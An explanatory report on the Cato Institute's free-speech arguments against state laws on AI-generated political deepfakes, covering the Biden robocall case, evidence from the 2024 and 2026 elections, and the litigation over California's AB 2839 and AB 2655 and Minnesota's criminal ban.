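# The Cato Institute on AI, free speech, deepfakes and election laws

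## Cato's argument against special laws for political deepfakes

A political deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that falsely depicts a political figure or an election event. Texas and California passed the first American laws against deepfakes of this kind in 2019. By July 2026, 31 states had passed such laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, although courts had blocked those in California and Hawaii. No federal law deals specifically with AI-made political ads.

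States have tried three approaches. Most of the 31 states require ads that contain deepfakes to carry a notice that the content comes from AI, usually only during the 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled. California restricts the people who distribute such media and also ordered social media platforms to block it, but a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the order to platforms. Penalties range from small fines to jail time, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

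The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes most special laws for political deepfakes. Its writers argue that the laws violate free speech or do more harm than the fakes they target. David Inserra, a fellow for free expression and technology, makes the fullest case. Holloway (2025) reported in *Arizona House Prepares For Cutting-Edge AI And Election Integrity Hearing* that Inserra spent four years on Meta's content-policy teams. Brent Skorup and Thomas Berry write mainly on the constitutional questions. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy, treats AI as a general-purpose technology and argues that broad rules written out of fear of a few bad actors will also block many harmless and useful applications.

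### The First Amendment rules

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and contains no general exception for lies. In the leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors had charged Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, with making that claim. Four justices wrote that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, and that the usual remedy for a lie is to answer it with the truth. Two more reached the same result under a somewhat more lenient test, and warned that prosecutions over false political statements are especially dangerous. Because no opinion had a majority, it is somewhat unclear how strictly courts must review laws against lies.

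A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. US courts presume such laws unconstitutional, and most must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) points out that a law against deceptive political speech is content-based whether or not its text mentions AI. Compulsory labels also raise the problem of compelled speech, which is speech the government forces someone to make. Courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure rules than to bans, though they may still strike down a disclosure rule.

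The First Amendment does not protect all false speech. States may punish fraud, and a person can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. A public figure who sues must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Cato wants to rely mostly on existing law to address deepfakes, so the strength of its argument depends largely on how many deepfakes these categories cover.

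### Inserra's testimony in Arizona

On November 14, 2025, Inserra testified before an Arizona House ad hoc committee on election integrity. *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, Republican Alexander Kolodin, wanted to know whether the state should regulate AI at all, whether now was the time, and what the rules should look like. Arizona had already passed two deepfake laws in 2024, and Kolodin had sponsored one of them.

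Inserra conceded that tricking people into not voting, or into voting on false information, harms democracy, but he argued that deepfakes had not yet done this on any significant scale. He recalled hearing serious warnings as early as 2018 and similar predictions before every election since. In 2024 the World Economic Forum polled hundreds of experts and ranked AI-powered misinformation as the greatest immediate threat to the world. Inserra told the committee that the predicted damage did not occur.

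He then compared the alarm to earlier fears about faked photographs. In 1911 President Taft complained of fake photographs of himself, his attorney general demanded that the practice stop, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed a law against it. When Adobe released Photoshop in 1990, experts predicted that nobody would trust a photograph again. People learned how photo editing works and stopped panicking, and Inserra expects the same with AI. The analogy has some force as a prediction about the long run, but it is less help with an election held before the public has adapted, and Inserra himself says that society has yet to adjust. Another witness, Diane Cooke of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the committee that in some studies people were no better than chance at telling real images from synthetic ones.

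Inserra also objects that AI is defined too broadly. Federal law describes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans. That would cover autocomplete and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A labeling law that used such a broad definition would require the same warning on a malicious fake and a lightly retouched photograph. Viewers might then distrust everything that carries the label, including honest material. The strength of this objection depends on the statute. According to MultiState, some states require a disclaimer whenever an ad contains AI-generated or modified content, while others require one only if the content is materially deceptive or depicts something that never happened. The first group has the problem Inserra describes, and the second mostly avoids it but requires a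 court to decide what is deceptive.

Inserra's main constitutional worry is parody. People across the political spectrum have used AI to mock Donald Trump, Gavin Newsom, JD Vance and Kamala Harris, and he regards this as the same kind of speech as a newspaper cartoon or a television impression. A ban may prevent such jokes, and a compulsory label may ruin them. Most state laws are meant to leave satire alone, either by expressly exempting it or by covering only media that a reasonable person would take as real. The reasonable-person test protects obvious jokes better than deadpan ones, which work because people briefly believe them.

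Inserra would apply existing laws against fraud, harassment and similar harms instead of adding new restrictions. If a state doubts that its statutes cover AI, it can clarify that they do. He would also add digital literacy lessons in schools, clear public information about how and when to vote, and support for the labeling standards that companies are already developing, such as those of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on ways to record where media came from. He also wants legislators to remember how AI helps campaigns. A candidate with little money can use it to make decent ads, or to address Spanish speakers in Spanish, in the candidate's own voice.

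The voluntary part of this program looks weaker after 2026. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a count by academics who track political advertising, found no AI disclaimer on 69 percent of the AI-made ads it had identified. Those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Literacy also faces a technical obstacle. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that favors stronger safeguards, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Inserra had recommended specialized detection services, not chatbots, so the result does not refute him directly. But many voters have chatbots at hand, and one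 in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to a survey by a political consultants' foundation cited in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

Cooke agreed with Inserra about education but disagreed with him about labels. She proposed transparency requirements that would put a watermark or other digital identification on all AI-made content, not only in election years. She compared this to a door lock, which a professional thief can pick but which people install because it stops most intruders.

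### Criminal penalties and private lawsuits

Inserra's testimony has little on how states enforce these laws. Skorup discusses enforcement in *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason written after a federal judge blocked most of California's ban in October 2024. Most states rely on civil penalties, he writes, but Texas and Minnesota made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes meant to influence an election. A violation in Texas can bring a year in jail. In Minnesota, a repeat offender faces up to five years in prison, and an official found guilty can lose office. Skorup worries that the word "disseminate" is so broad that it might cover a person who merely reshares a clip on social media.

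Skorup also objects to the private lawsuits that California's ban allowed. Any recipient of "materially deceptive content" (altered media that a reasonable person would take as authentic) could sue whoever distributed it, and the winner could recover attorneys' fees. Skorup calls this a bounty-hunter provision. A campaign's opponents could search for memes to sue over, and because the statute didn't define "distribution", an ordinary user who passed one along could be sued. He quotes a nonprofit official who helped draft the law and who said its real goal was to stop people from making the fakes at all, rather than to obtain damages or court orders. Skorup considers that close to a prior restraint, a rule that suppresses speech before it happens, though a supporter would see it as ordinary deterrence.

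Skorup incorrectly reports that a state appellate court declared Texas's deepfake ban unconstitutional in September 2024. As Powers Gardner and Cleland explain, the court struck down a broader, neighboring provision of the same statute, and the deepfake ban is still law. It covers only a fabricated video of a real person doing something that never happened, distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent both to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. Nobody has yet brought the kind of challenge that defeated California's ban, so the Texas ban's survival does not prove it valid.

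Skorup also leaves more room for labels than Inserra does. He thinks some state laws may survive in court, particularly those that require only a clear and simple disclosure. This is a prediction about how judges will rule rather than an endorsement of the laws, but it shows a difference of emphasis within Cato.

### The case for deepfake laws

Supporters of these laws first argue from timing. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for them, warns in its *Tracker* of state legislation that a deepfake could change the outcome of an election by appearing days or hours beforehand, too late to be debunked. The usual First Amendment remedy for a lie is a true answer. If that answer cannot reach voters before they vote, the remedy fails when they most need it. Public Citizen adds that the laws have had bipartisan support in every state that passed one, although governors in Louisiana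 and Virginia vetoed several bills.

A second argument concerns trust in the vote count. Powers Gardner and Cleland relay a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that someone used AI to manipulate public footage of the county's ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry less about a fake candidate ad than about fake evidence on election night. In the Arizona Capitol Times' *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025), an election-security specialist similarly said that interfering with ballots is very hard but damaging people's confidence in them is much easier. Experts in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) also raised an indirect form of this harm, in which voters stop believing real recordings.

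These concerns are serious, and the first answers the common reply that voters can simply hear the other side. But they do not justify every law aimed at deepfakes. Public Citizen defines election deepfakes as media that depict a candidate saying or doing things that never happened, so a statute with that definition would miss altered footage of a ballot count. Similarly, a deepfake of Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, violated neither of the state's two laws. A lawsuit filed after a last-minute fake may also come too late to help the voters who saw it, so the timing argument depends mainly on deterrence, which works only if the state can identify and punish the culprit.

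### The Biden robocall

The best-known American case tests that requirement, and both sides cite it. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI, and had disguised the caller ID so the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat. He later said he meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI.

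Inserra sees the episode as evidence that the system works. Officials quickly identified the fake and put out correct information about voting, prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, fined him $6 million. Inserra also takes Kramer's stated motive as a sign that not every deceptive use of AI is malicious. That point seems weak, since a voter who stayed home because of the call lost their vote whatever Kramer intended.

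In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted making the calls but argued that the statutes did not fit the facts. He called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and Biden, who won as a write-in, had not put his name on the ballot. Inserra attributes the acquittal to the peculiarities of that primary. This is partly fair, but a law that fails when the facts are slightly unusual is a poor deterrent, since elections produce unusual facts fairly often.

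Kramer has apparently not paid the fine either. When the FCC imposed it in September 2024, it gave him 30 days to pay before it would refer the matter to the Justice Department, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). More than a year later he was still refusing, the Associated Press reported in *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*. He also refused to pay $22,500 that a federal judge had just awarded to three voters, who won by default because Kramer ignored the lawsuit, which the League of Women Voters had brought. The judge also barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. No public report since then shows a payment. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines in a case about telephone companies, according to Birle's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T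 and Verizon* (2026). The ruling should make it harder for Kramer to challenge the fine in principle, but the government would still have to collect it.

Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million. Existing law therefore had some effect on a business with assets and a license to protect, but much less on the man who planned the scheme.

The case supports Inserra on public correction, which worked, but not on punishment under existing law, which largely did not. There is no sign that the call changed the result. The FCC's fine also rested on caller-ID spoofing, an offense that exists only for telephone calls. Had Kramer posted the same audio on a social network, the agency would have had no spoofing charge to bring. An AI-specific statute would not necessarily have convicted him either. A deepfake law that protects only "candidates" would have met the same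 objection that Biden was not on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland propose rules against the conduct itself, such as lying to voters about when and how to vote, that apply equally to a cloned voice and a hired actor. Their proposal is close to Inserra's suggestion that states clarify their existing laws, but they acknowledge more openly that some of those laws have gaps.

### Fakes in the elections of 2024 and 2026

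One recorded message in one state is weak evidence about deepfakes in general. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's catalog of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. According to *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025), they found that half of the content was not deceptive and that the deceptive half mostly reached people already inclined to believe it. Calvet-Bademunt also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in Britain, France, the European Union or the United States. Older tools such as Photoshop remained cheap and about as effective for misleading people, which favors Cato's view that AI needs no law of its own.

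The review covers cases that journalists noticed, so it could miss successful fakes that nobody caught. Calvet-Bademunt, who opposes bans, grants that the findings may not hold for local elections and may need updating as the technology improves. He also discusses the example closest to Public Citizen's fear, a fake recording in which the Slovak opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud. It spread shortly before the 2023 vote, and fact-checkers exposed it quickly. Its effect on the result is very hard to separate from the effects of distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment.

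The Wesleyan researchers put spending on AI-made ads at about $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. By October 11, 2026, they had counted 220 such ads and $137 million in spending, Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total after the election at $187 million and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The Wesleyan count includes any ad with visible AI content, so these sums don't measure deception. One of the New York ads in this style featured a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children.

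Other ads put real people in scenes that never happened. In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon and reciting an invented verse about a non-binary God. In Michigan, a political committee's ad showed Democrat Abdul El-Sayed at a board game with cards reading "Death to America", and included both written and spoken AI disclosures. In Georgia, ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments had no disclosure, and state law did not require one. Solender also describes an ad in which a synthetic version of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro boasts about data centers and political contributions.

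Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas race, and Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, lost races up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) both concluded that the ads had not swayed the election. This fits the prediction Inserra made a year earlier, and it deserves weight because campaigns had by then spent substantial sums on AI ads. The ads may still have had some effect, since a party can lose in a bad year even if its ads win it some votes, and nobody can rerun the Texas race without the deepfakes.

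The midterms also did not test the scenario that supporters of deepfake laws fear most, an anonymous recording released on the eve of a close local vote. The ads in Texas, Michigan and Georgia came from known campaigns and committees, ran for weeks, and drew public replies from their targets.

Experts who spoke to CNA thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust. Inserra's evidence, which is about election results, does not address that kind of harm, though his advice on literacy does. Local officials would be partly responsible for carrying out that advice. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers who met at Georgetown University just before the midterms concluded that election offices lack the resources and coordination to deal with AI. New Hampshire's quick correction in 2024, the strongest part of Inserra's example,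 depended on officials who could respond within two days.

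## California's ban on deceptive election media and its removal rule for platforms

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political comedy online under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign ad for Kamala Harris. An AI-generated voice imitating hers described her as a "deep state puppet" and said President Biden had exposed his senility at the debate. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video the same day, and it drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks to make it so. This account comes from Kohls's side, in the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, wrote for several of the people and companies that sued the state.

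That September, California enacted AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655, which applied to large platforms that host it. Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento ruled against both in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. He struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal statute that protects online platforms, and did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment too. Cato filed its brief in the appeal over AB 2655.

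### What AB 2839 required of Kohls

AB 2839 banned the distribution of materially deceptive content for 120 to 180 days around an election, depending on what the content showed. The law defined such content as digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take as authentic. The ban covered content that showed a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result.

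Anyone who sued had to prove that the defendant knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as a public figure must in a defamation case. This requirement protects a person who shares a fake by mistake, but it gives little protection to a parodist, who knows that the scene is invented.

The law allowed satire only with a label stating that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", so the word "parody" in the title of Kohls's video would not have been enough. The law also set a minimum text size for the label, and Mendez found that the label would fill the whole screen in many videos.

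Kohls posted his video 102 days before the election. If AB 2839 had been in force, he would have had to add the label or risk lawsuits from viewers under the provision that Skorup compared to bounty hunting.

### Mendez's rulings on AB 2839

On October 2, 2024, Mendez stopped the state from enforcing most of AB 2839 while the case continued. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney who shares political memes, later joined Kohls's suit. Mendez issued his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* on August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

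He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the Biden robocall and expert testimony that deepfakes can confuse voters, keep some from voting and reduce trust in the results. He described the danger as more serious than Inserra did to Arizona's legislators. California lost because of how it had written the law.

AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates, officials and elections. Mendez found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished a fake that hurt a candidate but not one that made the candidate look good. It favored some speakers too, by allowing candidates to distribute deceptive media of themselves, and broadcasters to air such media, if they attached a disclaimer. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny.

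California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, but Mendez answered that it went well beyond both. It punished content that was merely likely to cause harm, and it counted damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. Unlike fraud law, it did not require that anyone had relied on the lie and suffered for it. Defamation law also allows only the people whose reputations suffered to sue.

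The law then failed the requirement to use the least restrictive means. Mendez listed several narrower options. California could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could let only harmed candidates sue. It could also fund public education or encourage fact-checking. The first two options resemble the rules against lying to voters that Powers Gardner and Cleland propose, so the ruling leaves room for some regulation of deepfakes.

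The two sides' experts disagreed about whether corrections can keep up with fakes. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract and tend to stick in people's minds. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X attach context to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez sided with the challengers because the state had to prove that such alternatives would fail and had not. The Brennan Center's later tests weaken the case for relying on chatbots, but Community Notes does not depend on them, and the state would still bear the burden of proof.

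Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague. He gave the example of an AI-made video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects.

The Harris video is an even better example of the problem. Newsom had promised a law against it, but California's lawyers were inconsistent about whether the law covered it. Early in the case, they said that a voter who saw the video could have concluded it was real. Later they argued that Kohls's work fell outside the definition because it was parody and did not pretend to be authentic. When Mendez asked at oral argument, a year after Newsom's promise, whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

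California asked Mendez to save the satire provision by removing only its rule on text size. He refused because, without the rest of the ban, the provision would require labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive. He also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". This supports Inserra's objection to labels on parody, but it does not settle whether a state may require a small label on serious campaign ads.

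The order protects only Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee from enforcement. California did not appeal it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, so no higher court has reviewed Mendez's reasoning. Other trial judges have reached similar results. A federal judge blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026 and also found counterspeech a workable alternative. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that another federal judge ruled in September for a political committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law.

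### EPIC's defense of the law

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center in Washington, defended AB 2839 before the final ruling in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. The brief argues that Mendez should not strike down the whole law because some of its applications are unconstitutional. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate political content. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts and said that anyone who challenges an entire law under the First Amendment must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

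This is a demanding test. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Florida case was still going in June 2026, when a judge declined to decide it without a trial despite serious doubts about the law. EPIC argued that Kohls and the others had not met the test. Nobody had enforced AB 2839, so both sides were guessing about how the state would use it.

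EPIC then described applications it considered lawful. A fake video of an election official giving the wrong voting date resembles impersonating a government officer, which states may punish. A fabricated endorsement resembles misappropriation, the use of another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. In 1924, for example, a Washington court stopped a political party from falsely implying that a candidate had endorsed it.

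In its brief, EPIC also explains why counterspeech may work less well against deepfakes than against the lie in *Alvarez*. The government can publish a list of Medal of Honor recipients that anyone can check, but nobody can publish a list of everything every candidate has ever said. EPIC also cites research that found people cannot reliably detect deepfakes but think they can.

Mendez answered the *Moody* argument by reasoning that a viewpoint-discriminatory law is invalid in all its applications, so the court need not weigh the good applications against the bad. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. EPIC's main arguments concern categories of false speech and do not rebut this point.

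EPIC is persuasive about fake voting instructions, and Mendez himself suggested that a law limited to such statements might survive. EPIC makes a weaker case for the full statute. It acknowledges that AB 2839 lets more people sue than misappropriation law does, and takes no position on whether California could apply the ban to Kohls's own videos.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 covered websites, apps and search engines with at least one million users in California. Each platform had to give state residents an easy way to report deceptive election content and respond to each report within 36 hours, saying what action it had taken, if any. If the content met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours.

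Those conditions were similar to the ones in AB 2839. The content had to show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, in a way likely to harm the candidate, or show an official in a way likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. The removal rule applied from 120 days before an election through election day, and for 60 more days if the content concerned election officials. A platform was responsible only if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the content met the conditions. After removing something, it also had to find and remove copies. It had to label some ads, and deceptive content posted outside the removal period, with a statement that the media "has been manipulated and is not authentic".

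If AB 2655 had been in force when Kohls posted his video, and a viewer had reported it to X, X's staff would have had to judge whether it was covered. The video showed a candidate saying things she had not said, and it was likely to hurt her. The staff would still have had to decide whether a reasonable person would think it real and whether it was satire, which the law exempted without requiring a label but did not define. If they decided that it was deceptive and not satire, X would have had to remove it and look for copies, including Musk's repost. If X had refused, Harris could have filed a report herself and then asked a court to order the removal. The state attorney general and any district or city attorney could have done the same.

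The law did not penalize a platform for removing too much. Alliance Defending Freedom argues that platforms would therefore take down lawful speech to avoid lawsuits, and notes that the American Civil Liberties Union had warned legislators about this. Rumble, a video site that sued, receives an average of 12,000 hours of new video each day and relies on human reviewers. They would have had to check the statements of at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections and many officials. These numbers somewhat overstate the burden, because a platform's duties began only after a report and it was liable only for knowing or reckless failures. But a busy reviewer who was unsure about a video would still have had good reason to delete it.

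### Why Section 230 defeated AB 2655

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. If a user defames a neighbor on X, the neighbor can sue the user but generally cannot sue X. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, an effect called preemption.

This protection applies when a company runs an online service, the material comes from someone else, and the claim treats the company as the material's publisher or speaker. Only the last condition was in dispute over AB 2655. Mendez held that the law treated platforms as publishers, because deciding whether to keep or remove other people's posts is what publishers do. He compared labeling a post to editing it. He struck down the reporting system too, because it existed to trigger removals and labels. He also held that the reporting duty conflicted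 with another part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools to block objectionable material.

Section 230 does not protect platforms from every lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has allowed claims that a platform broke its own promise or designed a dangerous product, because the duties to keep promises and design safe products do not come from publishing. The statute also does not protect people like Kohls from liability for videos they make themselves. The challengers therefore needed the First Amendment to defeat AB 2839, while Section 230 was enough against AB 2655.

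Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the right to free speech. His injunction covered X and Rumble, and California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 protects. In return, Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee agreed that he did not need to rule on their constitutional claims. The agreement ends if the appeals court throws out his Section 230 decision.

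### Cato's brief in the Ninth Circuit

California appealed in September 2025, and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented his arguments to the Ninth Circuit in January 2026, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The case is *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. On March 18, 2026, the Cato Institute (2026) filed an amicus brief by Berry, Skorup and their colleague Sam Rutzick in support of the challengers.

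Cato argues that AB 2655 would require a platform's staff to review each reported post and decide whether it meets the statute's definition, because some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Cato considers this a publisher's judgment, even though staff would make it after the post appears.

California's main answer is that AB 2655 regulates platforms only as distributors. Under the common law of defamation, a bookseller or newsstand usually was not liable unless it knew or should have known about the unlawful material, unlike a newspaper, which chose what to print. In its opening brief, as its opponents quote it, the state adds that platforms need not search for deceptive posts and have to act only after a user reports one. The state also argues there that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because the law leaves them no editorial discretion over the content it covers.

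Alliance Defending Freedom replies that the law regulates a platform as a publisher precisely by taking away its choice about what to publish. The challengers also point to the duty to find copies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that platforms need not search. Both replies seem right. The distributor argument is stronger, because AB 2655 resembles the old rule for booksellers in holding a platform responsible only if it knows, or recklessly fails to recognize, that the content is covered.

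In response to this argument, Cato says that courts had already blurred the line between publishers and distributors by 1996. In 1933, Florida's supreme court held that a newspaper was not automatically liable for reprinting a false wire-service story. In 1992, a federal court protected television stations that had merely rebroadcast a national program. Cato infers that Congress did not intend Section 230 to depend on a strict division between the two groups.

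This history is weaker support for Cato's argument than Cato suggests, because the courts were mostly protecting businesses that could not have known about a problem, whereas AB 2655 applies after somebody has complained. The precedents about Section 230 itself help Cato more. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 bars both. It reasoned that a service liable upon notice would have to investigate a huge number of complaints and would tend to delete whatever people complained about. The California Supreme Court adopted this view in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Neither decision binds the Ninth Circuit, but that court has also described removing content as something publishers do.

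Cato's last argument is that a victory for California would let each state write its own speech code. Republican states might order platforms to remove some sexual or LGBTQ content, and Democratic states might do the same with medical misinformation or hate speech. Both might ban "election disinformation" but define it in opposite ways. This prediction is reasonable because the distributor theory would work equally well for any category of speech that a state chose to ban. Supporters of AB 2655 would therefore have to accept the same power in the hands of legislators they distrust.

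The Cato Institute's brief rests mainly on Section 230 and asks the court to affirm on that ground, though it brings in the First Amendment too. It cites *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court also said that platforms make protected editorial choices when they select and arrange other people's posts. EPIC, on the other side of the California litigation, used *Moody* for its demanding test for attacks on whole laws. Other groups that filed the same day as Cato put more weight on the Constitution. WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that relies on Section 230 and offers the First Amendment as a second reason to affirm. Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) argues that counterspeech remains an effective remedy and that California therefore cannot justify the law.

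If courts accepted Cato's main argument, which rests on Section 230, states could not impose removal duties of this kind. That ruling would not establish that such duties violate free speech, and Congress could amend Section 230 to allow them.

The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it reverses, the parties' agreement will end and the free speech claims against AB 2655 will return. California would then be in a weak position because, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, it has conceded that AB 2655 is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny, the test that AB 2839 failed before the same judge.

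## Minnesota's criminal ban and Colorado's compulsory disclaimer

Kohls also used his Harris video to challenge Minnesota's deepfake law, with much less success than in California. The courts held that the law did not cover the video because he had labeled it as parody, so he could not sue over it. More than two years after he filed the case, no judge has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Colorado requires a disclaimer instead of banning deepfakes. The first timely complaint there failed in November 2026, when a hearing officer found that the video in question was satire. Both laws remain in force.

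### What Minnesota made a crime

Minnesota's legislature passed section 609.771 in May 2023 and amended it in 2024. The current text, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, defines a deep fake as a recording, image or similar representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows a person's real speech or conduct, when that person did not say or do what is shown. The maker must also have relied substantially on technical means rather than another person's talent for impersonation. The law can therefore prohibit a cloned voice but not an impressionist speaking the same words.

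In Minnesota, distributing a deep fake is a crime only if the distributor knows it is a deep fake or recklessly disregards that possibility. The original law also covered anyone who reasonably should have known. The distributor must also intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and the person shown must not have consented. The ban applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins for a primary or general election.

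Texas also requires an intent to deceive, but Minnesota does not, so a satirist who hopes a joke will lose a candidate votes has the necessary intent. Minnesota's statute has no exemption for parody or labeled media, so the realism test is a satirist's main protection.

A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender meant to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. State and local candidates who are convicted also forfeit their nomination or office. Prosecutors, the person shown and any candidate likely to suffer harm can ask a court to stop the distribution. Minnesota does not extend that right to ordinary viewers, unlike the bounty-hunter provision that Skorup criticized in California.

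### Kohls v. Ellison

Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and a county attorney in September 2024. Franson had voted for the ban in 2023, and in 2024 she shared Musk's repost of the Harris video, which lacked the parody label on Kohls's original. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement while the case continued.

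Ellison submitted declarations from two experts, who both concluded that free speech could not adequately counteract deepfakes. One of them, Professor Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. ChatGPT had invented it and Hancock had failed to notice, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded his declaration, but this did not affect the result because she did not rule on the constitutional question.

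On January 10, 2025, Provinzino refused the injunction. She held that Kohls lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a real injury or a credible threat of one, and that Franson had standing but had waited too long to seek the injunction. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed on both points on February 9, 2026. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) reasoned in *Kohls v. Ellison* that a parody label signals to viewers that a video's statements should not be taken as fact, so a labeled video is not a deep fake under the statute and Kohls had no reason to fear prosecution.

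Kohls said he posted some videos without labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of this. He also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work and so cost him income. Colloton answered that users had retweeted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had not shown that the law had deterred anyone or that he had lost money.

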